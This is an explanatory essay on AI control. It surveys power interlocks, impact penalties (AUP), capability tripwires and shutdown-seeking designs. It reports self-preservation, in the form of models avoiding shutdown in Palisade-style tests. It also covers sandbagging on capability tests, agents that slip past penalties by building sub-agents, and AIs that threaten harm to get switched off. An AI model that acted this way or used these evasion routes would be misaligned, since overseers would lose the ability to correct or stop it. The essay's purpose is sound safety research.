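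The agent's owner, however, would have a reason to raise the limit. If a new machine would let the factory make 25 paperclips a day, a limit of 2,000 would prevent the owner from using it. The owner could double the limit, and after five doublings it would be 64,000. Each increase might look reasonable at the time, since nothing in $U_p$ distinguishes ordinary growth from a dangerous gain.

To solve this, a regulator would have to prescribe a method, such as a maximum ratio between $U_p$ and its value during a period of supervised operation, rather than one number for every agent. Awarding two points per paperclip instead of one doubles $U_p$ without giving the agent any more power, and changing the discount rate from 0.99 to 0.999 raises it from 1,000 to 10,000.

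Holtman regards the acceptable level of risk as a policy question, to be weighed against the benefits of using the agent. He has also worked on technical standards for the EU's AI Act. In online comments, he said that when a standards committee can't agree on how to verify that a system is safe enough, the standard includes no way for that system to comply. The Act still leaves companies some other legal routes to the market. If a committee applied this approach to a power limit, a company would need evidence that $U_p$ rises when its agent becomes more powerful, as well as a cautious number for the limit.

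### What researchers have tested

Holtman's 2021 paper does not simulate the safety-interlock agent, and nobody appears to have published an implementation since. The nearest evidence is Holtman's earlier proof, in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), that a related safety layer works in what he called non-hostile universes, which exclude worlds where some unstoppable process damages the agent.

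*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) then simulates an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps. At first the agent earns two points for each petrol car and one for each electric car. After its sixth action, people decide they prefer electric cars and update the reward function so that the agent loses two points for each petrol car. In each step, the agent can make ten cars of either kind, or make nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby to delay the update.

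An ordinary agent lobbied, because keeping the more generous reward function for longer was worth giving up one car. When its lobbying was effective enough, people never made the update. Holtman's agent never lobbied, however effective lobbying was. When an update arrived, its reward included a balancing term equal to the difference between what it could expect under the old and new functions, so it lost nothing by the change. It therefore behaved as if no update would ever come, as does the later planning-world version.

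The simulation supports the claim that an agent can lack a direct incentive to resist correction. It doesn't test the parts that worried Byrnes, because Holtman calculated the best policy from a correct model of the toy world. The simulation also has no power limit.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tested a related idea with agents that learn. Hudson's agent chooses an action and also whether to accept or reject any update to its goal. Its reward for an action is the value that it would expect under the original goal if it rejected updates, plus a small bonus, δ, for accepting them. Applied to the paperclip factory, where a shutdown counts as an update, this gives:

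| Choice | Accept updates | Reject updates |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1,000 + δ | 1,000 |
| Disable the button | 995 + δ | 995 |

The agent does best by leaving the button alone and accepting updates. It counts only its immediate reward, but can still act with foresight because that reward includes a prediction of long-term value. Hudson reports that agents learned the intended behaviour in two gridworlds, simple environments made of squares, and accepted both shutdown and major changes of goal.

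Hudson warns that the method doesn't discourage an agent from blocking updates when it loses nothing by doing so, so developers should make sure the agent loses a lot by disrupting the update channel. The same applies to Holtman's planning world, where the agent leaves the button alone only because disabling it would mean 5 fewer paperclips. If the most productive way to run the factory also cut the button's cable, the agent would have no reason to choose another.

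## Can gains in power be penalised instead?

An interlock has no effect until the agent's power passes the limit, and then it stops all useful work. A penalty acts earlier, because every gain in power reduces the agent's reward. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed the best-known version, attainable utility preservation (AUP), in *Conservative Agency* (2019). They wanted to limit the lasting damage that an agent with a badly chosen reward could do before people could correct it.

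### One step with two other goals

The designers give the agent its main reward *R* and a set of auxiliary goals, which it never has to pursue. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the highest discounted total the agent could collect for auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in situation *s* and then did its best at that goal. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

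The numerator is the total change in what the agent could achieve. Dividing by the denominator makes the units of the auxiliary goals irrelevant, and λ sets how severe the penalty is.

Suppose the cup robot's auxiliary goals are sorting post and sweeping floors, and treat fetching the keys to the locked offices as a single step:

| | Could earn by sorting post | Could earn by sweeping floors |
|---|---|---|
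| Do nothing | 40 | 60 |
| Fetch the keys | 50 | 80 |

The changes add up to 30 and the scale is 100, so the penalty for fetching the keys is 0.3λ points. With the keys, the robot gets six extra cups over a two-hour round. It fetches them if λ is 10, when the penalty is 3 points, but not if λ is 25, when the penalty is 7.5.

A step that lowered the two figures to 30 and 40 would be penalised just as much. Penalising losses makes the agent avoid damage, since a broken conveyor belt makes many goals harder to achieve. Turner and colleagues hoped that an agent which preserves its ability to achieve many arbitrary goals would also preserve its ability to achieve the one its designers should have specified, so they drew the auxiliary goals at random.

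### What counts as doing nothing?

The penalty needs a baseline, a state of affairs to compare the agent's action with. Using the world as it was at the start gives the agent a reason to stop changes that have nothing to do with it. Another choice is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that earns its reward by saving a vase from a conveyor belt. Without the robot, the vase would have broken, so the robot keeps being penalised for the intact vase until it puts it back on the belt to be smashed.

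The penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that same step, which can understate delayed effects. Suppose an auxiliary goal pays one point for every step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996. Disabling the off switch now is worth 250 points for that goal. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch one step later. The difference is only 1, although the real choice is between staying on and shutting down. To correct this, the agent can use a model of the world to predict what happens if it does nothing for several more steps after either choice, and compare the results at the end.

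Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five small grid worlds. The agent should avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a vase back on the belt after rescuing it, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
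| AUP, looking several steps ahead | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, looking one step ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Penalised only for losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The last row shows why the penalty must count gains too. Staying on increases what the agent can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone gives it no reason to accept shutdown. The full version passed every test, but its designers knew the tests in advance, and two of the grids exist mainly to expose faults in rival baselines.

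### How large should the penalty be?

The agent ignores the penalty if λ is too small and does nothing useful if λ is too large. Suppose picking up a cup changes the cup robot's other abilities by 0.4%, because it takes a moment the robot could have spent on post or floors. At λ = 250 the penalty equals the point the robot earns for the cup, so it gains nothing by picking the cup up. In the grid worlds the threshold was much lower. Reaching the goal was worth one point but ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ gradually until the agent starts to be useful. That is sensible if a useful agent appears before a dangerous one, which the method can't guarantee.

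*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states based on Conway's Game of Life. The agent earned reward for building or removing patterns of cells, and the researchers separately measured how much it disturbed green cells that its reward ignored. AUP used only one auxiliary goal, which a small network derived from 100,000 steps of random exploration. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

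| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

An agent with a cruder penalty, on any change to the starting cells, caused fewer side effects in some of the static tasks but usually earned no reward when new cells appeared at random. At high values of λ, the AUP agent stopped moving. AUP's overall results were good for 2020, especially with a single auxiliary goal that nobody had chosen by hand. But disturbing green cells is a side effect, not a gain in power, so the SafeLife results are weak evidence of whether AUP would restrain an agent that could gain influence over people.

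*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from weaker overseers and adjusts λ during use to meet a target rate of violations.

### Power to achieve which goals?

Turner later thought that penalties based on random auxiliary goals wouldn't restrain a superintelligent agent. It might build a device that keeps its measured ability to achieve those goals constant, and then gain as much power as it liked. Turner instead proposed penalising the agent for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. In the same way, a factory manager might ask for plenty of paperclips this month but forbid any increase in capacity.

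Critics doubted that this distinction would hold outside the example. They asked whether repairing a broken machine, switching to better steel or making people work longer hours increases capacity. Pursuing a goal over time consists largely of becoming more able to achieve it, so the reward and the penalty directly oppose each other. One critic expected such an agent either to do nothing or to ignore the penalty, depending on λ.

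The same critic imagined an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory. It would be penalised for reading biology textbooks, because that makes it better at its job, but not for letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic, because that doesn't make it any better at designing viruses. Turner replied that the aim was to prevent power-seeking by very capable systems, but agreed that the equations didn't work as well as hoped. The critics seem right that an agent's own reward is a poor guide to harm. Holtman's power limit uses the same quantity and so has the same weakness, although it doesn't require the agent to pursue and avoid the same thing.

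### Protecting people's power

The pandemic example suggests measuring what people can still do. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measure how much a person's next few actions determine what state the world ends up in. They trained assistants to help one user in 5-by-5 grid worlds that also contained a bystander. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, the trained assistants reduced the bystander's control in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistants' abilities and training goal.

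The highest figure came from assistants that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps. The lowest came from assistants with the same abilities that were trained to maximise the user's control. AUP could miss this harm, because an assistant can take control away from a bystander without changing what the assistant itself could achieve.

Yang and colleagues then trained assistants to maximise both the user's and the bystander's control. Of 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new assistant increased the bystander's control in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned less reward.

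Heitzig and Potham go further and make human power the AI's whole objective. They described algorithms for this in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), and Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the measure from a list of conditions it should meet. Let $C_g$ be roughly the probability that a person would achieve goal *g* if they tried, reduced for delay. With the setting they recommend, the person's power in bits is

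$$I=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,2}$$

Someone who is certain to achieve whichever of four goals they choose has 2 bits of power. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the person has 0 bits. The AI then combines everyone's power, giving the most weight to the people with the least power.

The AI doesn't need to know what anyone wants, which avoids a major source of error. But this objective brings back some of the behaviour that AUP penalises. According to Heitzig and Potham's analysis, the AI would usually let people pause it but would probably stop them from destroying it, since they would permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them achieve their goals, and it could gain more power than the people it helps. The 2026 work is theoretical and includes no practical tests of these predictions.

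### Letting something else hold the power

An agent can keep its own measured power low by building a sub-agent, a second system that holds the power instead. In the 2020 online essay *Appendix*, Armstrong shows how this defeats AUP. In his example, a robot earns its reward when any robot presses a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Any robot that enters an alcove along the corridor permanently gains the ability to teleport, which represents becoming very powerful. The auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach.

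Each step towards an alcove makes the red button easier to reach and so incurs a penalty. The penalty works at first when λ is large, because the robot zigzags down the corridor and always stays two moves from the nearest alcove. But if there are spare parts nearby, the robot can build a second robot without moving. It is still two moves from an alcove, so its own ability hasn't changed and it incurs no penalty. The second robot walks into the alcove and teleports to the blue button. The first does nothing from then on, which never incurs a penalty under the step-by-step baseline.

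The loophole exists because the penalty depends on what the first robot could do if it adopted a different goal, but takes the second robot's program as fixed. Armstrong's longer essay, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, explains that including the second robot is hard because the designers would have to define which objects count as sub-agents and what each one "could" do. If a robot's program is fixed and sends it straight past the red button, it can't turn towards the button any more than a rolling boulder can.

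Changing the baseline helps only partly. If the baseline is a world where the first robot never acted, the penalty continues after the sub-agent starts. The sub-agent must then avoid giving the first robot more power, but it can still gain power for itself. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* also reports that sub-agents let an agent become stronger than the penalty allows, but not weaker. If the first robot has to give away its only legs, it is penalised for the lost abilities unless the sub-agent will obey its orders.

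The agent may not need a sub-agent to avoid the penalty. In one of Armstrong's grids, a robot makes itself unable to turn while walking. It can then pass close to the red button without a penalty, because it has removed its own ability to reach the button.

Turner called this the main remaining problem in measuring impact. A reviewer questioned how free the sub-agent would be, since it must keep the first robot's abilities balanced and would incur a large penalty by weakening that robot. Armstrong replied that the sub-agent could help or hinder the first robot just enough to keep the measure steady, and otherwise do as it liked. Designers could try to count everybody's power, but one critic warned that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming too capable.

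Other designs have the same problem to different degrees. An imitator builds sub-agents about as often as the person it copies, and a quantilizer at most 1/*q* times as often. A myopic agent gains from building a sub-agent only if the benefit comes within the agent's horizon. A counterfactual oracle can't build anything, but colluding oracles could get people to build a hostile AI for them. Under a limit on divergence, starting a sub-agent counts once towards the agent's total, and nothing the sub-agent does later is added. None of these restraints applies to the sub-agent unless somebody builds it in.

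### The interlock that stops only one of them

Holtman's interlock handles part of this better than AUP, because the projected reward $U_p$ counts every paperclip the agent expects, whoever makes it. If the agent predicts that a planned sub-agent will push the total past $U_{\max}$, the interlock stops the agent before it finishes building the sub-agent. This matters because an agent whose own computer is protected can still become more capable by building a cleverer program elsewhere.

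A sub-agent is dangerous when its power becomes apparent too late. Suppose the factory's $U_p$ is 1,000 and the limit is 2,000. The agent starts a purchasing program that it expects to raise $U_p$ to 1,500, so the interlock doesn't trigger. A month later the program finds a way to control the world's supply of wire, and the agent's projection of $U_p$ jumps to 4,000. The interlock stops the agent, but the purchasing program keeps buying wire.

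Holtman expects that such a program would have no interlocks of its own, because the agent designs it to make as many paperclips as possible in the planning world, and an interlock wouldn't help with that. Like the interlock, the stop button halts only the main agent. Holtman describes the general problem of stopping every sub-agent in an emergency as unsolved.

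## Could an AI be made to switch itself off when it becomes too capable?

Holtman's interlock works only in an agent that calculates how much reward it expects, which few trained networks do explicitly. A simpler interlock would test the AI's abilities directly. Every few seconds, a program would give it a hard physics question that wasn't in its training data, and shut it down the first time it got one right. The questions would limit how capable a running AI could be, and the short intervals would leave it little time to improve far beyond that limit.

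But if the AI has a reason to stay on and works out what the questions are for, it can answer wrongly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on ability tests when told that high scores would restrict their deployment.

Adding more tests doesn't help if the AI recognises them. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) imagine a coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code on a random 1% of tasks, passing 1,000 tests would reduce that chance to less than 1 in 20,000. If it could recognise the tests and behaved well only on those, passing all 1,000 would leave the chance at 50%.

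Tests that look exactly like ordinary work would be better, because an AI that hid its ability in the tests would have to hide it at work too. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) also proposes a statistical test that uses only the sequence of rewards an AI earns to tell sandbagging from real inability. Both remedies still leave the AI with a reason to hide its ability. The alternative is to give it shutdown as a goal, so that it tries to pass the test.

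### When stopping is the best outcome

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied idealised agents whose predictions needn't add up to 1. If an agent has seen history *h* and takes action *a*, let μ(*e* | *h*, *a*) be the probability that it next observes *e*. They interpret any shortfall as the chance that the agent dies and observes nothing more:

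$$P(\text{death}\mid h,a)=1-\sum_e \mu(e\mid h,a)$$

A dead agent receives no reward, so death has a value of 0. If the paperclip factory's agent receives 0.6 for an ordinary day, on a scale from 0 to 1, working is better than dying and the agent avoids death. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, an ordinary day is worth −0.4, death is still worth 0, and the agent does best by dying at once. In most reinforcement learning, subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the agent's behavior, but here it makes the agent seek death instead of avoiding it. Martin and colleagues prove both results for an agent that knows how its world works.

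They suggested using negative rewards as a tripwire, a mechanism that stops an AI when it becomes dangerous. An agent that became competent enough to destroy itself would do so instead of making itself more intelligent, and nobody would have to define or test for a dangerous level of ability. They admitted that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that it would be hard to give it a fairly safe way to stop.

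An agent that has to learn about its world may also misjudge what can stop it. Suppose it starts out thinking it equally likely that a switch does nothing and that each press has a 50% chance of killing it. After surviving ten presses, it will put the odds at 1,024 to 1 that the switch does nothing. It can never observe its own death, the outcome that would prove the other theory right. Martin and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, one such learner becomes sure that it will survive its current course of action, even if the danger is real.

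### Useful work as the price of shutdown

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes giving an AI shutdown as its only final goal. The AI would be useless if it could shut down at will, so its designers put an obstacle in the way, which people remove once the AI has done enough work. For example, designers who worry about hacking could keep the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock. Until the AI can break the lock, it works for access to the safe. If it learns to break the lock, it opens the safe and shuts down, so it has no need to hack anyone else.

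Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing. For example, it could mean that the AI's use of computing power falls below a set level. They also think a shutdown goal avoids a problem they call entrenchment. An agent told to make a thousand paperclips might assign a 99.999% probability to having succeeded and still keep making and counting more, because each extra check slightly raises that probability. An agent that has shut down can't keep checking, though it could still take excessive precautions beforehand. They expect that simply trying to shut down would be more reliable than first trying to disempower the people who might interfere.

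*Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, an online essay from 2023, proposes an AI whose first goal is to shut itself down and whose second goal is to do a useful task. The AI is allowed to shut itself down once it solves a "tripwire problem" that is too hard for it at first. This problem could lie just outside the subject the AI is supposed to work on, or it could be one that only an AI that understands its own situation would notice. The essay also raises the moral concern that an AI with feelings might suffer from wanting not to exist.

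Designers might prefer an AI that is indifferent to shutdown, but if it values a short run and a long run equally, any small improvement to the long run gives it a reason to resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses how Cullen and colleagues avoided this by training agents in grid worlds to choose each possible run length with equal probability. In one example, an agent can finish after two steps or extend the game to five and collect more coins, and it does each half the time. It would keep doing so even if the longer game offered vastly more coins, so the method can sacrifice a lot of useful work.

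### A weak wall inside a strong one

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Conitzer develops the idea into a general rule that any dangerous ability should first make it easy for the AI to shut itself down. The AI runs inside two sandboxes, which are barriers that limit what a program can reach. The inner one is deliberately weak, and the outer one is as strong as the designers can make it. A simple, reliable shutdown button sits between them. The AI's main goal is to shut down by pressing the button, and its second goal is to help people through a restricted channel, such as text messages.

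If designers worry that the AI will gain free access to the web, they can set up a public website that opens the inner sandbox as soon as anybody visits it, and tell the AI the address. An AI that learns to reach the web, or to persuade a person to visit the site, can then switch itself off at once. If designers worry about manipulation, they can also provide puzzles about what people think. These puzzles must be easier than manipulating the people the AI talks to, or the AI will learn to manipulate them first.

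An AI whose only goal is to press the button might find a way to press it without shutting down, then gather resources to press it again. One whose only goal is to shut down might choose a destructive method. Conitzer therefore suggests the combined goal of pressing the button and thereby shutting down.

### Four assumptions

Conitzer also asks what would have to be true for the valve to guarantee safety. The informal theorem describes each AI by a list of scores, one for each ability. It assumes that for every dangerous list *c* there is a list *a*, lower on every score, for which the following hold:

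1. Any AI with abilities at or above *a* can get out of the inner sandbox.
2. Before trying anything stronger, people build and fully evaluate an AI with abilities *b*, somewhere between *a* and *c*.
3. That AI immediately leaves the inner sandbox and presses the button.
4. People then immediately stop building stronger AIs.

The conclusion is that nobody ever builds an AI with abilities *c*. Suppose the abilities are persuasion and hacking, each scored out of 100, and an AI becomes dangerous at 80 for persuasion and 40 for hacking. The sandbox opens at 50 and 20. Before reaching the dangerous levels, people build an AI that scores 65 and 30. It shuts down, and they go no further.

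The guarantee fails if the exits don't cover every danger. Designers might account for persuasion and hacking but forget the ability to design viruses. An AI that scores 80 for persuasion and only 10 for hacking might also be dangerous, but it couldn't use an exit that requires 20 for hacking. Conitzer therefore wants a separate exit for each worrying ability.

The AI's abilities might also increase suddenly. If one training run takes it from 45 and 15 to 85 and 45, nobody tests the intermediate model whose results should have served as the warning. The stronger AI may still press the button, but by then a dangerous system exists and safety depends entirely on what it does. If it has learned some other goal or delays pressing the button, the guarantee fails even though the sandbox was well designed.

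The last assumption is that companies won't respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox slightly and restarting the AI. Conitzer thinks a restart might be reasonable if people first studied what happened and learned something that made them comfortable continuing. But each firm would face pressure to accept more risk than its rivals, and repeated restarts would make the valve pointless.

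Companies already have a weaker version of such limits. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2024) described "tripwire capabilities", dangerous abilities that oblige a company to add strong and possibly costly protections. According to thezvi's newsletter article *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes OpenAI's assessment, the company judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and released the model with stronger safeguards. The limit in Conitzer's theorem is much stricter, because the company would have to stop building stronger models at that point.

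Conitzer says we can't prove in general that adding the valve to other precautions does no harm, because an AI that escaped might turn out to be good for people. Proving it requires assuming that people want every uncomfortably capable AI to stop. The valve can still help if its designers miss a danger, since the AI may develop some other ability that opens an exit before the danger arises.

### How much should shutdown be worth?

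An AI might spend all its time looking for a way out and do no useful work. Conitzer expects that designers can make giving up the better choice for the AI before long, and thinks companies will want AIs that are good at deciding when to give up. A company might still leave out the valve to avoid even a small loss of effort.

The factory example shows how hard it could be to strike this balance. The agent's ordinary work earns 10 points a day and is worth 1,000 in total. Suppose shutting down earns a single reward of *W*. An agent that can reach the button gets *W* if it presses it today, or 10 + 0.99*W* if it works one more day first, so it presses at once only if *W* is more than 1,000.

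If *W* is 2,000, an agent that can't yet reach the button will spend a day trying only if its chance of success is above about 1%. If *W* is 101,000, a 0.01% chance is enough. If shutdown has absolute priority over work, any chance is enough, and the factory may never make a paperclip.

A modest *W* causes a worse problem, because the agent would prefer taking over its competitors, worth about 7,660 points, to a shutdown worth 2,000. The valve would therefore fail just when the agent became powerful. Holtman's ceiling on reward would prevent this by limiting every plan to 1,500 points, so that shutdown at 2,000 would always be better. A shutdown goal therefore seems to need either a limit on the reward from the other goal or a priority so strong that it may waste a great deal of effort.

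### Harmful ways to stop

People usually switch off a machine that misbehaves, so an AI whose goal is to be switched off has a reason to misbehave. The factory agent could wreck machines until its supervisors pressed the button. Soares and others raised this objection in 2015, before Goldstein and Robinson's proposal. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can make misbehaviour a slower way to get shut down than finishing the work. For example, people could respond to misbehaviour by cutting the AI's computing power until it is almost off and can't do anything to speed up its shutdown. If it finished its work instead, they would shut it down fully and immediately.

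Critics of the proposal pointed out online that a shutdown-seeking AI could threaten to blow up a building unless people switched it off. The risk of being switched off would discourage an ordinary AI from making such a threat. One defender answered that people should commit to shutting the AI down as soon as it makes a plausible threat. That would prevent most of the damage, but the AI could then get itself shut down more quickly by making a threat than by doing any useful task, so it would be fairly safe but of little use.

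Conitzer's button helps because pressing it should be easier for the AI than frightening anyone. Designers could also combine the valve with a penalty on side effects, such as Turner and colleagues' penalty on changes in what an agent can achieve. The combination protects people only if the AI finds the button first and the penalty covers the harm it might do before pressing it.

### Making other AIs to finish the job

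An AI that wants to stay off might build a second AI to help it reach the shutdown button or to make sure nobody restarts it. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to be careful, because it would face the same difficulty as human designers in giving a new AI the right goal. They think it might therefore build sub-agents that also seek shutdown.

One critic asked why a shutdown-seeking AI should care what a sub-agent does after the AI has shut down. This objection seems right if the AI's goal concerns only its own shutdown, because it would then have reason to avoid creating a sub-agent that might keep it running, but not one that might hurt people later. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that an AI seeking permanent shutdown may have less reason to protect itself than one that expects to wake up again. But other critics feared that an AI seeking permanent shutdown would destroy everyone who could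 restart it.

Conitzer adds that an AI could help similar AIs shut down before stopping itself if it uses one of the decision theories that let counterfactual oracles collude. One possible remedy is to give the AI the goal of shutting down without help from other AIs.

It may also be unclear which system has to stop. A language-model agent can run as many copies, write code that trains a modified version of itself, and keep its memory in a separate file. In the online discussion, Goldstein suggested that shutdown for some agents could mean no longer adding to the memory file. A critic replied that the program could keep acting on its existing memory or start a new file elsewhere.

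### When people come to depend on it

The valve could do harm if it shuts the AI down late. Suppose the AI takes ten years to solve the puzzle and reach its button, and by then it runs hospitals and power stations. When it stops, people lose services they can't easily replace. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an AI either solves straight away or never solves.

People could go back to an earlier, slightly weaker model if they had time. That wouldn't work if the shutdown was caused by a change in the world, such as a widely published discovery that revealed the solution, because the earlier model could use it too.

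### A stated goal and a learned one

Telling an AI that its main goal is to shut down doesn't ensure that it has that goal. Conitzer gives the example of a model trained to complete every objective it receives. If the model is told that shutdown is its main goal and its work is secondary, it might postpone the shutdown and make large changes to the world to finish the work as well as possible.

In tests, ordinary models have not always followed instructions to allow shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when Palisade's script was about to interrupt their work on mathematics problems. Adding an instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4 still avoided it in 2% of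 runs.

In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, clearer instructions on how to shut down eliminated resistance to shutdown in three leading models. Instructions can therefore work well, but in these tests the models only had to accept shutdown, not seek it, and none would have caused serious harm by staying on.

Goldstein and Robinson propose training the goal directly, by rewarding an AI whenever it presses a shutdown button. But the AI might learn to value pressing the button, then disconnect it so that it could keep pressing without shutting down. A critic also expected a general-purpose model to learn that buttons matter only in training and ignore them elsewhere. Goldstein and Robinson accept that a dangerous AI could imitate a safe one during tests, and that their proposal does little about this. The valve therefore has much the same weakness as the simple capability test, because an AI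 that secretly wants to stay on can leave the puzzles unsolved.

### A limit that ignores the AI's goals

Governments could instead limit the computation an AI may use, whatever its goals are. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, proposes this in *How to not build AGI*, part of *Keep the Future Human* (2025). His proposal would cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ operations and the speed of a running system at 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips by the essay's figures. At full speed, a system would use up the whole 10²⁷ operations in about 116 days.

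Chips could enforce part of this. A meter on the chip would allow a set amount of computation and then require a new licence signal. Withholding the signal would switch the system off. Aguirre argues that governments could check compliance through a handful of large companies, because so few firms make the chips and the machinery needed to produce them. The limit would work even if the AI didn't want to stop, and the AI couldn't avoid it by deliberately failing a test.

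But the amount of computation a system uses is only a rough guide to its ability, and ability is only a rough guide to danger, so the cap would stop a huge but harmless system and could miss a small, dangerous one. The cap also needs an international agreement that includes at least the United States and China. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for the same performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI systems improved at that rate, work that takes 10²⁷ operations now would take about 10²⁵ in five years, and governments would have to keep lowering the cap to maintain the same limit on ability.
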